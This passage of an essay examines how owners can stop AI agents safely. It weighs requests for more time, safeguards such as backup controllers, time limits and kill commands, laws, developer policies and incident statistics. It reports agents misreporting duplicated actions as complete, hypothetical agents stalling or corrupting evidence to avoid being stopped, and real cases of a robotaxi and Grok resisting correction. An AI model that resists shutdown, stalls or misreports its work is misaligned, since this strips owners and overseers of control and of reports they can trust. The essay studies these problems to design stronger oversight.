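Even the agent's knowledge of the state has gaps. In Li's experiments with delayed requests, agents that had duplicated a payment or an email usually reported the task as complete. Perez adds that a capable agent could deliberately corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it.

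### How much is a request for more time worth?

Suppose owners send 1,000 stop commands. Of these, 900 go to agents that report honestly, and 5% of those arrive when an immediate stop would cost $100. The other 100 go to agents that try to avoid stopping and always ask for more time. The owners receive 45 honest requests for time and 100 from the other agents, so only about 31% of the requests are honest.

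Granting every request saves 45 × $100 = $4,500. It also gives 100 agents extra time to do what they like. If each does harm worth w dollars on average in that time, granting requests is worthwhile only if

100w < 4,500

which means that w must be below $45. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what an owner can change. Listening more carefully won't make the requests more honest. Limiting what the agent can do during the delay brings w down, and if the agent loses all its access while a backup controller runs the stop routine, w is close to zero. The owner can then allow the delay every time, without asking the agent's opinion.

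### Four safeguards

The owner can approve stop routines before the task begins. When a stop command arrives, the agent loses its access and a backup controller runs the routine that fits the current state, so the agent gains nothing by asking for more time. If the agent wrote the routines, someone has to check that they contain only the steps needed to stop the task safely.

The drawback of an approved routine is that it can fail in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose the shop's old database has just failed, and only the agent has noticed. The approved routine would still point the website back to it. A routine that tests the old database first would avoid this, but it might have to leave orders off, which would lose the shop up to $3,600 by Monday.

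A fixed time limit on the delay should run from the stop command and not restart if the agent asks for more time. With a 15-minute limit, an agent that stalls while the shop's orders are off costs the shop $15 in lost sales. But Knight Capital's system averaged about 1.3 million trades every 15 minutes, so the limit must also restrict what the agent may do in that time. If the agent really does need 16 minutes to halt safely, the limit causes the harm that the delay was supposed to prevent.

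When an agent is transferring money, a separate program can check both bank accounts for a debit with no matching credit. It should read the bank's records, since the agent could have written anything in its own log. Each check takes time, and the program may miss information that only the agent has. If the program wrongly refuses a delay, the owner bears the full harm of an immediate stop.

People are also unreliable checkers. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they approve actions without looking at them. If an agent often asked for more time, users would probably approve those requests the same way. Firm rules don't always help. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only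 about 3% of such cases.

The owner needs a command that stops everything, even in a state the agent has marked unsafe for stopping, because the other safeguards can fail. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a stop routine at the time. The command should cut off the agent, the checker and the backup controller, as an emergency stop on a machine overrides everything else. If the agent was right, stopping will leave damage such as a missing $100 or an open wound. The owner may accept that if the alternative looks worse, but should also have a separate command that stops only the agent and lets the backup controller finish.

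Stopping everything is also hard. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them. Stopping the model doesn't stop requests already under way, and cutting the power can destroy the logs that show how far the agent got.

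An agent that obeys every stop command also needs a reliable way to tell who sent it. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match an agent's owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

Return to the heating controller, whose software takes four minutes to overwrite. A stop command arrives after two minutes, and the agent truthfully reports that an interruption now would leave the controller unable to start. Whether the building keeps its heating depends on details that someone settled earlier:

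| Safeguard | The controller survives if | The controller fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Approved stop routine | A separate program has approval to finish writing the file | Nobody planned for a stop at this point |
| Time limit | The limit is at least two minutes | The limit is one minute |
| Separate check | The checker can see that the update is under way | The checker can't see it and refuses the delay |
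| Command that stops everything | The owner waits two minutes before using it | The owner uses it at once |

The safeguards work best together. An ordinary stop command would cut off the agent and start the approved routine, which would have to finish within the limit, and the owner could use the stronger command at any moment. Someone would still have to work out the routine beforehand, and doing so for a new kind of task may take longer than the task itself.

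Another approach is to make stopping the default. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorization. An agent could then gain time only if somebody else acted. It would also know when the authorization was due to expire and could be in a resting state by then. But a late renewal would stop every task on those processors, including those going well.

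### What laws say about stopping

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, adds that the overseer should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene", and that the system must not be able to override its built-in constraints. The Act therefore gives the decision to a person. But it doesn't define "a safe state" or say in what order to shut things down or what to preserve. Perez points out that whether a halted agent is in a safe state depends on which parts of the system have been stopped.

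South Korean law comes closest to writing the delay argument into a statute. The head of a central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has "good cause" not to. A company could claim good cause by arguing that a sudden shutdown would do more harm than good. That may be true, but the company earns money while the system runs, so its claim deserves the same caution as the agent's.

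Perez finds a related weakness in the AI Act. A business must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. But the supplier writes those instructions, and the business has no independent way to find risks they leave out.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, including training runs and any modified versions under their control. Developers would have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown, and to take into account that it could disrupt critical infrastructure. They would have decided for themselves how to weigh that harm.

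In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would give the government a role in this decision. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Perez explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures after certain incidents, and that the developer would have to preserve the model and its operating records. The bill doesn't specify the order in which to apply the measures. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats.

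These examples are among the more demanding. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. None of the 40 sets out the steps of a safe stop. Perez left out laws that govern an existing activity, such as traffic codes, so relevant rules may exist elsewhere.

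### What developers say

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models puts human control first. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page draft from September 2026, which Microsoft intends to guide its models from 2027. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent that followed the code would halt between a transfer's debit and credit if someone told it to, so another program would have to complete the transfer or return the money.

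Claude's constitution advises the model to raise concerns before a task rather than midway. This advice is about the model's own objections, so an agent that cited it as a reason to ignore its owner's stop command would be misreading it.

Besides the fallback script for a half-arranged meeting, OpenAI's 2023 white paper calls for agents to be unable to block a user's attempt to shut them down, as Bengio and colleagues note. The two proposals are compatible because the fallback runs outside the agent. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system similarly forbid agents to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

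The Singapore Consensus companion report recommends giving the surrounding system the power to stop an agent and keeping the stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. It also recommends milder measures than a full stop, such as slowing an agent down, pausing it or isolating it. But a pause can disrupt a task as much as a full stop, since pausing between the debit and the credit leaves the same $100 missing. The report partly addresses this by making whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. That may be the business that uses the agent, the company that provides the platform, or both.

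Perez finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in their policies for their most dangerous models, commit to delaying a model's development or release under certain conditions, but that none of these policies provides for halting a model already in use. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that future AI systems may do much of the risk analysis themselves and be good at hiding evidence, and it calls for very high standards of evidence in response. Perez considers this a poor answer to a system that can hide evidence. The same objection applies to any stop procedure that relies on the agent's own report.

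### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez also studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database and set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two language models from different companies independently classified the remaining 1,213 by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Their answers matched in 80% of cases on the first question and 60% on the second. Perez settled the disagreements with a fixed procedure and personally decided those that involved physical harm or autonomous systems.

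In 972 incidents, about 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped it with existing means but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing.

| What was missing | All 632 incidents | Physical harm | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to stop the system | 506 | 13 | 5 |
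| Technology to stop it | 126 | 51 | 30 |

Legal authority was the more common gap overall, but for autonomous systems the technology was usually missing. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. In these cases, a law requiring someone to stop an agent wouldn't have helped much without a working way to do it.

Companies, regulators and courts caused most of the 241 stops that occurred, while technical mechanisms built into the systems caused only 32. Perez found just two cases in which a system resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. An agent that delays stopping by claiming it is a bad moment to stop therefore remains mainly a future problem, or one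 that people haven't recognized in their reports.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The database contains only reported incidents, so a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to appear in it. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the two models had agreed, and changed five. The number of legal gaps is large partly because of a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal problems, even though no technology can reliably screen them out in advance.

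The classification doesn't record what state a stopped system left behind or whether stopping it did harm. It supports the view that people stop harmful AI too rarely, but it can't show how often an unprepared stop would have made things worse.

### Should the stop command come first?

Each extra condition on a stop gives people another reason to hesitate, and those who want an unconditional stop can point to the 340 incidents in which nobody used the means available. Hesitation can be fatal even with a simple machine. In February 2026, a rider at a station near Boston fell at the bottom of an escalator and their shirt caught in the steps. Surveillance video showed people passing for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the rider died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone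 else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon that no finite penalty for ignoring a stop command can rule out disobedience for every possible task. If the penalty is 1,000 points, for example, an agent still gains by disobeying when the task is worth 1,001. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon propose ranking obedience to the stop command above all other goals, so that the agent compares tasks only among the options in which it obeys. An agent built this way wouldn't weigh the harm of stopping against the command.

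The opposing argument is that someone still has to weigh that harm. A power station that loses its controller at the wrong moment can hurt people who had no part in the decision, and the agent's obedience does not reduce the harm to them. Owners may also delay a stop if they expect it to cause damage. Perez notes that Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the problem, since their proposal depends on other systems being able to make everything safe once the agent has stopped.

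When a backup controller can bring the task to a safe state, the agent can obey a stop command immediately. Obeying immediately still conflicts with safety when only the agent can finish the job, as with a surgical robot in a hospital where no surgeon could take over in time. If the robot could refuse to stop, the patient's safety would depend on its judgement, but an instant stop could kill the patient. It would be better not to start the operation until a surgeon is standing by. If the operation can't wait, the hospital and the patient should agree beforehand on how long the robot may continue after a stop command and who may cut it off sooner.
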